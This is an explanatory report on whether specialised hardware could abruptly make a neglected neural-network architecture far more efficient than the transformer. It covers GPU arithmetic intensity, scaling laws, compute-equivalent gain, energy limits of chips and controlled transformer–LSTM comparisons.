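# Could New Hardware Make a Neglected AI Architecture Suddenly Far More Efficient?

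## What the question means and how an architecture's advantage is measured

A neural network's architecture determines which numbers it combines, through which operations and in what order. Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer or a close variant. Companies train and run these models on accelerators, chips built to speed up AI workloads. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. The transformer, run on these chips, is the incumbent architecture.

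Chip designers have tuned accelerators to the models that customers already run, and model designers have chosen models that run well on those accelerators. Some researchers suspect that this process has left better architectures unused. If they are right, a new kind of chip could quickly make a neglected design far cheaper to train or run. That would break the trend for forecasters who extrapolate from past AI progress and for regulators whose rules depend on counting computing power.

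### Training, inference and the transformer

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. During inference, the weights stay fixed while the network produces outputs for users. Engineers measure the work in both by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes one very large block of operations, while inference takes a small number per request for as long as people use the model. A new chip could help with training but not inference, or the reverse.

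A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of nearly identical blocks. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens according to relevance scores, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's list separately. Both steps are mostly matrix multiplications. The main exception is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn the relevance scores into proportions.

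### Why GPUs run large, regular matrix multiplications best

Modern NVIDIA GPUs contain circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply small blocks of numbers (four by four, for example) in one step. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, operations that programmers cannot express as matrix blocks run on other cores on the chip. *FlashAttention-2* (2023), a paper on faster attention software, gives the peak rates for NVIDIA's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication and 19.5 trillion for other operations. At those rates, an operation outside a matrix multiplication takes 16 times as long. Part of the gap is due to precision, because the first rate is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 32-bit numbers.

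Memory sets a second limit. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and the two activities overlap, so the slower one determines the running time. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves from memory. NVIDIA's older V100 chip can perform 125 trillion matrix operations per second and move about 900 billion bytes per second, a ratio of about 139 operations per byte. A program with a lower intensity leaves the arithmetic units idle for part of the time.

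The same layer of a network can be limited by arithmetic or by memory, depending on how many examples the chip processes together. NVIDIA gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. When the chip processes 512 examples together, it uses each weight 512 times per fetch, so the intensity is 315 and arithmetic is the limit. When it processes a single example, the intensity drops to 1 and the chip reaches less than 1% of its peak rate. Engineers call this percentage the workload's utilisation.

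NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the intensity of multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix, with two bytes per number, as MNK / (MK + NK + MN). Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices has an intensity of 2,730, while multiplying a matrix by a single vector always has an intensity below 1. Regular shapes also matter, because the GPU divides the result into fixed-size tiles, often 128 × 128, and computes every tile in full. In one of the guide's examples, a matrix slightly too large for its tiles needs 0.39% more arithmetic than one that fits them exactly, but the GPU performs 1.5 times as much.

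A network that skips scattered zeros or updates a small state one step at a time tends to run badly on a GPU, even if it needs little arithmetic.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's error falls as training compute grows. A common form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss (the average error in predicting the next token), C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves of this kind to small models of several architectures, with a floor of 1.9. A better architecture can have a smaller a, which lowers the whole curve, or a larger b, which makes it steeper.

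Such fits can be inaccurate when researchers extend them far beyond the runs they are based on. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used an early scaling law to recommend putting less of any extra compute into data than Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later found to be best. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the first study. Neglected architectures have usually been trained only in small runs, so extending their fits calls for even more caution.

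### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) gave a name to the suspicion that the winning architecture won partly because it suited the available chips. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the algorithmic parts by 1989, but the field took about three decades to accept the approach. The CPUs of the time were poorly suited to matrix multiplication because they were bad at doing many simple calculations in parallel and had limited memory bandwidth. GPUs, which engineers had designed for graphics, solved this problem. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats, with a paper published a year later, which described doing the same task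 with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Her present-day example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design with unusual routing steps, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. She also mentions unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights scattered through a network. It compressed networks well, but the chips of 2020 could not take advantage of it. She expected the next few generations of chips to correct this.

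Hooker writes that the field may now be in the middle of a hardware lottery, but concedes that the evidence is thin because nobody can rerun the past with different chips. Her history establishes that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades. It is weaker evidence that hardware is holding back another one now, because histories of this kind leave out ideas that failed on their merits.

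Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, both of Google DeepMind, took the argument further in a 2025 essay for Computer Architecture Today, the ACM SIGARCH blog. They describe a feedback loop, called co-adaptation, in which hardware speeds up certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. Researchers rewrite all sorts of problems as matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of work on chips and compilers. They warn of an efficient but brittle monoculture, in which one basic limit of the favoured approach could stall progress. A different kind of hardware has trouble competing because it needs software support to attract users, but needs users to attract software support.

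Recent chips illustrate the loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation doubled the speed of matrix arithmetic, while the units that compute exponentials improved more slowly. Softmax, which uses exponentials, became the bottleneck in attention. Programmers first responded with a new version of the attention software that replaces the hardware exponential with short polynomials. NVIDIA then changed the chip itself. It states that Blackwell Ultra doubles the throughput of the exponential units. Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, cites the company's claim that the next generation, Rubin, raises exponential throughput two to four times, depending on the number format. NVIDIA thus changed its chips to speed up one step of the transformer, and it would have no comparable commercial reason to add circuits for a design without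 customers.

Co-adaptation also has benefits. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, describes the lottery as double-edged because it speeds up research by concentrating effort on what already works but can delay ideas that do not fit. The paper's candidate for a neglected idea is text diffusion, which refines a whole noisy passage step by step instead of writing one token after another. This choice is debatable because text diffusion models commonly use transformer blocks.

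### Sutton's reply

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present a counterargument to their own warning, drawn from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over the course of 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, while most computer-chess researchers were still trying to encode human understanding of the game. He finds the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

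On this view, deep learning won fairly because it kept improving as compute grew. Shared hardware is then an advantage, because improvements to one platform accumulate and ideas compete on more equal terms.

Sutton's argument is strong against hand-built knowledge, but it applies less to the choice at issue here, between two architectures that both learn from data and improve with compute. Sutton also notes that the winning chess program used special hardware, so the machines available at the time partly determined which method could scale. Hooker's position is also limited, because it offers no test for telling a suppressed architecture from an inferior one.

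Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, citing Kaplan and colleagues, say that doubling compute improves loss by only around 5%, which they read as a sign that the current approach may run out of room to improve. The figure is best treated as rough, because their essay is an opinion piece and they disclose that AI tools helped compile some of its references. It also describes only the current architecture, and a rival's loss could improve just as slowly with added compute. If the figure is right, though, even small architectural improvements are valuable, because lowering loss by 5% at equal compute would match the gain from doubling compute.

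### Splitting the cost into two factors

A useful comparison has to separate the architecture from the chip. The cost of reaching a given level of performance is the product of two factors:

cost = operations needed × cost per operation

The first factor is a property of the architecture. The second depends on how well the architecture, software and chip fit together, and its "cost" can be money, time or energy. The hardware penalty is the ratio of an architecture's cost per operation to the incumbent's on the same chip.

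Suppose a neglected design needs a tenth as many operations as the transformer but has a hardware penalty of 20 on a GPU. It then costs 20 ÷ 10 = 2 times as much to run as the transformer, so anyone who tests it on a GPU will conclude that it is half as efficient. On a chip that removes the penalty but otherwise costs the same per operation as the GPU, the design costs a tenth as much as the transformer.

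The design has become 20 times as efficient, but the field has gained only a factor of 10, because everyone could already use the transformer. A new chip may also remove only part of the penalty. Cutting it from 20 to 5 makes the design twice as efficient as the transformer, but with any remaining penalty above 10, the design is still less efficient. The fair comparison is with the transformer on the best GPU available when the new chip arrives, so progress in GPUs during the years of development reduces the gain.

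The 20-fold penalty is hypothetical, but it is close to the 16-fold gap on the A100. Workloads with very low arithmetic intensity can have much larger penalties.

Software can change the second factor without any new chip. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes FlashAttention, a program that computes the same attention as the standard version but ran two to three times faster because it keeps its working data in the chip's small, fast memory. This made exact attention competitive in speed with approximate methods, which had been promoted as faster. The speedups depend on particular GPU generations, so this too was a case of fitting the incumbent architecture to its chips.

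### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure for the first factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and it works for architectures as well. The steps are:

1. Train a model by the new method with compute C, and record its performance.
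2. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the same performance, with both methods using their compute as well as they can.
3. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method needs five times as much training compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Training compute is the common unit because it predicts general capability fairly well. Test scores are harder to compare, since an improvement of five percentage points may mean much more on one test than on another. Davidson and colleagues caution that the gain depends on the baseline family of models, and that a large gain on one benchmark does not imply an equal gain elsewhere.

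Gundlach and colleagues turn the single number into a function f(C). The new method with compute C / f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Scaling laws show why this matters. If the old architecture has constants a and b, the new one has a′ and b′, and both have the same floor E, then

f(C) = (a / a′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

With equal exponents, the second term disappears and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new architecture has the steeper curve, the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found such a scale-dependent gain when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent design. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one.

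Compute-equivalent gain, when counted in operations, excludes the hardware penalty. The design in the worked example has a gain of 10 on both the GPU and the new chip, even though it is poor value on the GPU and excellent value on the new chip. A published gain of 10 is therefore not enough to show that a design saves money.

### How sudden is sudden?

A tenfold improvement means little without a rate to compare it with. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied jumps in the history of technology, measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. For quantities that grow by a constant factor each year, as AI compute and efficiency roughly do,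 the size of a jump is

years = log(jump) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

A 10-fold jump against 3-fold yearly growth is log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1 years.

The answer depends on the trend chosen. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is about 2.5-fold a year, and another that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 10-fold a year.

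| Trend used for comparison | Growth per year | 10-fold jump | 100-fold jump | 1,000-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| Worked example | 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Training compute | 4.1× | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| Compute and efficiency together | about 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

According to one critique, the efficiency estimate may be too high by about a factor of 10. Correcting it would lower growth to about 2-fold a year and lengthen the time needed for a 10-fold jump to 3.3 years.

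In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100, so nothing in the table would qualify. With 3-fold growth per year, a 10-year jump would have to be about 59,000-fold. Those thresholds suit slower technologies, though. Two years of progress at once could matter a good deal to a company or regulator that plans one year ahead.

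Timing also affects the count, because the method subtracts the years that passed. Suppose the 10-fold gain is spread over three years, against a trend of 3-fold a year. If the gain adds to ordinary progress, total progress is 270-fold and the discontinuity is still 2.1 years. If it replaces ordinary progress, the field improves only 10-fold when the trend would have brought 27-fold, so there is no discontinuity.

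### Three conditions for a yes

For new hardware to make a neglected architecture suddenly far more efficient, three things have to be true together.

**The architecture needs far less work at useful scale.** A large compute-equivalent gain in a small experiment doesn't establish this, because the gain can shrink or grow as compute increases. Full-scale tests of these designs are also expensive. In the worked example, matching a frontier transformer on GPUs would cost twice as much as the transformer did, and a laboratory would have to spend that money before knowing whether the advantage holds.

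The question assumes that hardware is holding the neglected architecture back. But an architecture may be rare because it trains badly or gives worse results, which no chip will fix. It may also lack only good software, in which case the gain could come without new hardware, and the dominant architecture may already have had a similar gain from its own software.

**Suitable hardware can arrive quickly and in volume.** Hooker said that developing a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and cited an estimate of $7 billion for a manufacturing plant in 2017. These figures are old, but they suggest that a new layout of ordinary transistors, which can use existing factories, could be ready within a few years. Hardware based on new materials needs 10 to 20 years by her account, long enough for a large gain to arrive as part of the trend. A handful of prototype chips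 cannot train a frontier model, and manufacturers hesitate to build many chips for an architecture that nobody yet uses.

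## Theory: how much energy and time a different kind of chip could save

How large a hardware penalty a new chip could remove depends on where today's chips spend their energy and time. Published figures are enough to estimate a rough upper limit, which is far higher for some kinds of network than for others.

### The energy cost of fetching numbers

Chip designers measure the energy of a single operation in femtojoules (fJ), each a millionth of a billionth of a joule. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists typical figures for chips made in a 7-nanometre process, a manufacturing generation (newer generations have smaller numbers). Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 210 fJ. Reading 64 bits takes 7,500 fJ from a small memory on the chip, 350,000 fJ from HBM2, a generation of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips, and 1.3 million fJ from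 ordinary computer memory. Since 64 bits hold four 16-bit numbers, fetching the two numbers for one multiplication takes half the energy listed for each memory.

| Step | Energy (fJ) | Compared with the multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 210 | 1 |
| Fetch both from small on-chip memory | 3,750 | 18 times |
| Fetch both from HBM2 | 175,000 | about 830 times |
| Fetch both from ordinary memory (DDR3/4) | 650,000 | about 3,100 times |

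Most of the difference comes from how far data has to travel. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire. This takes energy proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, which grows with its length. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2023), puts this energy at about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre. At that rate, moving a 16-bit number one millimetre takes more energy than seven multiplications.

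The energy gap between arithmetic and memory changes slowly and unevenly. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, cites figures from Google's chip designers showing that between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, the energy needed to read on-chip memory fell only 1.3- to 2.4-fold, while the energy needed to read off-chip memory fell 6.3-fold. Off-chip memory seems to have improved more slowly in recent years. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models the new HBM4 memory and finds that it uses 0 to 6% less energy per bit than its predecessor when both run at top speed, depending on voltage.

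These figures overstate the problem for matrix multiplication, because a chip can use a number many times after fetching it. Google's TPU does this with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) reports that a 256 × 256 array reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold.

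Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched, shows how much reuse matters. By Lemieux and Overton's figures, a multiplication and an addition together take 320 fJ, or 160 fJ per operation, while fetching a byte from HBM2 takes 43,750 fJ. The next table applies these figures to the three matrix examples from the previous section.

| Example | Operations per byte | Arithmetic (fJ per operation) | Fetching (fJ per operation) | Most that free fetching could save |
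|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer, one example at a time | 1 | 160 | 43,750 | about 270-fold |
| Same layer, 512 examples together | 315 | 160 | 139 | 1.9-fold |
| Two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 2,730 | 160 | 16 | 1.1-fold |

The last column overstates the possible savings, because control circuits, registers and on-chip wires also use energy and would remain. Even so, it shows almost no savings from lower-energy off-chip memory for very large matrix multiplications, the work GPUs do best. A network that uses each weight once per fetch spends about 250 times as much energy per operation as those multiplications do, which is roughly the largest energy gap that off-chip memory alone could explain. Transformers also fall into the top row when they generate text for a single user, so a chip whose memory uses less energy would help them too.

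Keeping all the weights in small on-chip memories would cut the energy in the top row about 40-fold. In-memory computing, which does the arithmetic inside or beside the memory that holds the weights, is meant to reduce the rest. The on-chip memories have to be small and close to the arithmetic circuits because, according to Dally, reading a word takes 5,000 fJ from a local memory of a few kilobytes and 50,000 fJ from megabytes of memory elsewhere on the chip.

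*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) similarly concluded that, for accelerators in general, memory accesses set a minimum energy per operation, so very large gains are possible only when the main memory is mostly idle. Few algorithms leave it idle unless someone designs them together with the chip.

### How far digital chips are from physical limits

Arithmetic also has a minimum energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation at its peak rate, which is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

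Most of that gap is out of reach for ordinary electronics. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of it CMOS, the standard transistor technology, could close. Their calculation starts from Landauer's bound and adds what a working chip needs:

- A transistor must hold its state reliably despite thermal noise, which takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy.
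- A single 4-bit operation switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors.
- Each switch also charges at least one wire.

Ho and colleagues gave every quantity a range, drew values at random and combined them. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to compare it with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, because the energy a simple multiplier uses grows with the square of the number of bits in its inputs. This leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way spanning about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold.

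Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs. At that rate, ordinary progress would improve efficiency by a factor of 207 in about 21 years. A chip that delivered the whole improvement at once would count as a moderate discontinuity by the AI Impacts standard. But transformers could also use more efficient digital arithmetic, so most of the gain would not depend on changing the architecture.

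The estimate is narrower than its headline suggests. It counts only the wire lengths inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out main-memory access, which dominates in networks with little data reuse. It also excludes analogue, optical, reversible and in-memory designs. It is therefore an upper limit for better versions of today's chips, and unconventional hardware could exceed it.

Saving energy also saves little money. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. On those figures, even a chip that used no energy would cut the combined cost by only 9%. Saving energy matters more to a data centre that cannot get a larger power supply, and it would matter more to everyone if chip prices fell towards manufacturing cost.

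### Better transistors and better designs

*Communications of the ACM* published an attempt to separate what AI chips gain from smaller transistors from what they gain from design. The article, *Defying Moore*, sorts a neural network's operations into three groups, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or latency (time spent waiting) limits them. It combines the groups with the formula

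speedup = 1 / (r₁/s₁ + r₂/s₂ + r₃/s₃)

where each r is a group's share of the running time and each s is how much faster that group runs in the newer process.

At 3 nm, engineers can fit 6.7 times as much circuitry into the same area as at 12 nm and run it 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. The model holds memory bandwidth constant because designers can attach fast memory to chips of either generation. For a transformer-like workload, arithmetic limits 64% of the running time, bandwidth 26% and latency 10%. The overall speedup is then 2.9-fold, which the article calls the best case for typical workloads. Under a traditional reading of Moore's law, three generations would give an 8-fold speedup.

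The constant bandwidth accounts for most of the shortfall. If bandwidth doubled over the same period, the formula would give 4.7 instead of 2.9. The result also depends on the workload. On a V100, arithmetic limits 72% of the running time of BERT, an early transformer, and for that workload the formula gives 3.2. The model usually predicted somewhat larger speedups from the V100 to the A100 than the researchers measured. It predicted 2.3-fold for BERT and 1.8-fold for a recommendation system, but the measured speedups were 2.1-fold and 1.2-fold.

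The second half of the article keeps the process at 12 nm and changes the design. Its example chip, Galileo, is a grid of simple cores with small local memories and a network that pushes data to the cores that need it. A version with roughly the arithmetic capacity of the 7 nm A100 came out 2.5 times as fast in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training, with six to seven times the energy efficiency. A larger version came out 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training, with three to four times the energy efficiency. It was slower than the H100 on BERT training, where the GPU benefits from 8-bit arithmetic.

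Galileo exists only as a simulation. The researchers recorded the operations that standard benchmark programs perform, then modelled how long Galileo's cores and on-chip network would take to execute them. They estimated its power and area with design tools and scaled the results to 12 nm. The GPU figures come from real systems and include all the losses from running real software. The H100 in the comparison is the 350-watt version, which peaks at 756 trillion operations per second, while the 700-watt version reaches 989 trillion. The study covers training on a single machine and doesn't test a large language model. Instead, the researchers rely on BERT's similarity to newer models.

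Dally's figures are a reason for caution about the energy claim. On a GPU, fetching and decoding an instruction and its operands adds 2,000% to the energy of an ordinary multiply-add, but only 16 to 22% to that of a matrix instruction. With matrix instructions, GPUs have already removed most of the overhead that specialised chips traditionally avoid. *Defying Moore* attributes Galileo's advantage largely to moving data less, which is plausible, but confirming it requires a working chip.

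Even if the simulations are accurate, the speedups range from 1.1- to 2.5-fold and apply to networks that GPUs already run well. Designing a new chip takes about 18 months by the article's estimate, so specialised chips for the transformer could arrive as soon as chips for a rival architecture. A neglected architecture would then have to beat the transformer running on its own specialised chips, as well as on GPUs.

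### Giving up the guarantees of digital logic

Larger savings would require chips that work differently. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) argues for chips that compute using the natural behaviour of their components. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip for one kind of task. Several of the paper's authors work at Normal Computing, which develops physics-based chips.

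The argument starts from four guarantees that conventional chips provide. Real components have memory effects, feedback and noise, so a designer has to use energy, time or extra circuitry to suppress them. More complete suppression requires more of these resources.

| Guarantee | What it means | What a chip could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Statelessness | A logic component's output depends only on its present input, and separate components hold the memory | Store and process data in the same component |
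| One-way signals | A component's output does not affect its input | Let connected components influence one another until they settle on an answer |
| Determinism | The same input always gives the same output | Tolerate errors in return for a lower voltage or a faster clock |
| Synchronisation | A central clock keeps signals in step | Let different parts run at their own pace |

Some of the savings follow from physics. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so a chip that tolerates enough noise to run at half the voltage uses a quarter of the energy per switch. A multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a digital circuit may need only a few analogue components. A circuit can also replace many operations with one physical process, for example by settling into a state that solves a set of equations. Thermodynamic and oscillator-based chips use this approach.

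Aifer and colleagues say the total saving is difficult to estimate and give no figure. The energy account above suggests that statelessness is the guarantee that takes the most energy in networks with little reuse, because separating memory from logic forces data to travel between them. Lower voltages and simpler multipliers would save much less energy in such networks.

Aifer and colleagues expect neural networks to suit noisy hardware because the networks repeat a few kinds of operation and often work well at very low precision. Digital chips already take advantage of low precision. Lemieux and Overton describe NVIDIA's 4-bit format, introduced in 2025, and explain that the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the precision. Digital chips therefore already achieve some of the energy savings that an analogue chip might have offered.

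As Aifer and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantees let engineers build large systems out of simple parts without analysing how every component affects every other. Giving them up makes a chip harder to design and understand, and is usually worthwhile only for problems that can be solved without them.

### Amdahl's law

A new chip rarely speeds up a whole program. If it runs a share x of the program's original running time s times as fast, the overall speedup is

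1 / ((1 − x) + x/s)

This is Amdahl's law. The overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − x), however large s becomes. Aifer and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their own chips and that a similar one applies to energy.

If the new unit handles 90% of the work and runs it 10,000 times as fast, the whole program runs 9.99 times as fast. With a unit only 100 times as fast, the program would still run 9.2 times as fast, so nearly all of the extra speed is wasted. To make the program 100 times as fast, the unit would have to take over more than 99% of the work.

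Applied to the energy figures above, the law shows that the savings from a more efficient multiplier depend heavily on the network. When a network performs one operation per byte fetched, arithmetic accounts for 0.4% of the energy, so even a perfect multiplier that used no energy would save only that much. For the largest matrices, arithmetic accounts for 91%, and the same multiplier could cut the total 11-fold. A more efficient way to multiply therefore needs a network with a lot of reuse, and such networks already suit GPUs.

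Loading data onto the chip and reading it off add to the part of the running time that doesn't speed up. Aifer and colleagues report that small prototypes often lose their advantage on larger problems because these transfers take too long. The speedup researchers measure on the core calculation alone can therefore be much larger than the one a user would see.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed program, but Aifer and colleagues propose changing it. Many algorithms have settings that shift work from one step to another, so a designer can move more of it onto the fast unit. They suggest judging a chip by the best version of an algorithm that anyone can devise for it. This is reasonable, but the new version may need more work in total. A version that runs entirely on a unit 20 times as fast, but needs 30 times as many operations to reach the same performance, is slower than the original.

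### The argument from the brain

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while an H100 GPU can draw 700. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which an H100 at full power would use in about seven months. According to Lemieux and Overton, the largest training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs for months.

The comparison is rough because a language model takes in far more text than any person does, and copies of it can serve millions of people after a single training run. The brain also starts with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 20 watts don't include the energy that took. But the gap is so wide that we can still conclude that physics permits a system that learns and reasons on very little power.

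It is much harder to conclude that a trainable architecture this efficient is within reach. The brain's low power use may depend as much on its physical material as on how its cells are connected. Brain cells store and process information in the same place, send slow signals, and build and repair their own connections. Copying only the pattern of connections might gain little, and nobody knows how to manufacture the rest.

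Training is another obstacle. Aifer and colleagues report that training physical hardware directly has usually produced quite simple algorithms. Researchers have spent years adjusting ordinary neural networks to work well with gradient descent, the standard training method. They have done far less of this for physical systems, some of which give the method almost no signal to follow. Training in simulation often fails too, because the real device never quite matches its model. For the same reason, settings that work on one chip may not work on the next, whereas anyone can copy digital weights exactly.

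The brain avoids simulation because its connections adjust themselves in response to local conditions. Researchers have built small electronic networks that learn in a similar way, using a circuit on each connection to change that connection's conductance. Aifer and colleagues consider this the most powerful form of physical learning, but they list doing it at scale on a chip as an unsolved problem.

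### From a physical ceiling to a useful algorithm

Physical arguments of this kind set limits on the energy and time that operations need, but they cannot establish that a useful algorithm can be built from the operations that need the least. Aifer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one of the simplest digital circuits, a NOT gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It performs one logical operation per clock cycle, but a digital simulation of its electrical behaviour may take millions of floating-point operations. In that sense, the physical circuit does far more than its designers use. They concede, however, that a system can take a lot of computation to simulate without being able to calculate anything else of interest.

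They describe the design problem as finding an overlap between the algorithms that can perform a task and the algorithms that a given physical structure runs efficiently. For language, the first group includes the transformer. An alternative chip is useful only if the overlap contains an algorithm that learns about as well as the transformer, either with a similar number of operations or with enough savings per operation to outweigh the extra operations it needs. The energy figures don't show that such an algorithm exists.

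## Controlled experiments: architectures compared at equal compute

Only experiments can show whether a neglected architecture needs fewer operations than the transformer. Researchers train both designs, count the operations each one uses and compare how far the loss falls. The count doesn't depend on how fast the hardware runs each operation, so a design that runs slowly on GPUs can still do better in this comparison. If it reached a much lower loss with the same number of operations, it would be a good candidate for new hardware.

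The only large gap found in these comparisons so far favours the transformer. Modern rivals have beaten the transformer by about twofold at most.

### The transformer against the LSTM

Before the transformer, most neural language models were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads one token at a time and updates a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that acts as its memory. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an RNN with gates that control what enters and leaves the state. Each update depends on the result of the one before, so a GPU cannot process all the tokens of a text at once, which it can do with a transformer. The LSTM is therefore an obvious candidate for a design that lost because of hardware.

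Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and one-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights on the same web text. For each design, they separately tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. They then fitted a scaling law, with the floor of 1.9, to the best results at each level of compute.

| Design | a | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
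| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The transformer's advantage is 7.9-fold for getting within 3.4 of the floor, as mentioned in the first section, and 29-fold for getting within 2.5. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold, somewhat above the 60-fold that an earlier analysis of published models attributed to the same change.

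Most other changes to language models had small effects. Gundlach and colleagues swapped individual parts of a transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured each gain:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Training with the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
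| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply. The 2017-style transformer reverses four changes, and multiplying their separately measured effects gives an expected penalty of a factor of 3.55. The measured penalty was a factor of 1.33. Multiplying published gains will therefore probably overestimate a new architecture's potential.

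Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern from tests on a 165-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Three improvements that work at any scale together gave about a 3.5-fold efficiency gain, while he estimates a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer itself at large scale. The 3.5-fold figure mixes the two cost factors, because one of the improvements, FlashAttention, computes the same attention faster. He also tested only one model size and relied on earlier literature to decide which improvements depend on scale.

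### Why a better exponent is easy to miss

Under the formula for a scale-dependent gain, exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 make the transformer's advantage proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

Suppose an old and a new design perform equally well at 10¹⁷ operations, but the new one has a better scaling exponent. The table shows how the new design's gain grows with compute for two differences in exponent, one as large as the difference between the LSTM and the transformer and one much smaller.

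| Compute used by the old design | Gain, exponents 0.067 and 0.093 | Gain, exponents 0.050 and 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.6× | 1.5× |
| 10²¹ | 13× | 2.3× |
| 10²³ | 48× | 3.5× |
| 10²⁵ | 170× | 5.3× |

The two designs' losses differ little at first. After a tenfold increase in compute, the new design's loss above the floor is 6% lower than the old design's in the first case and 1% lower in the second. A researcher could easily attribute either difference to tuning.

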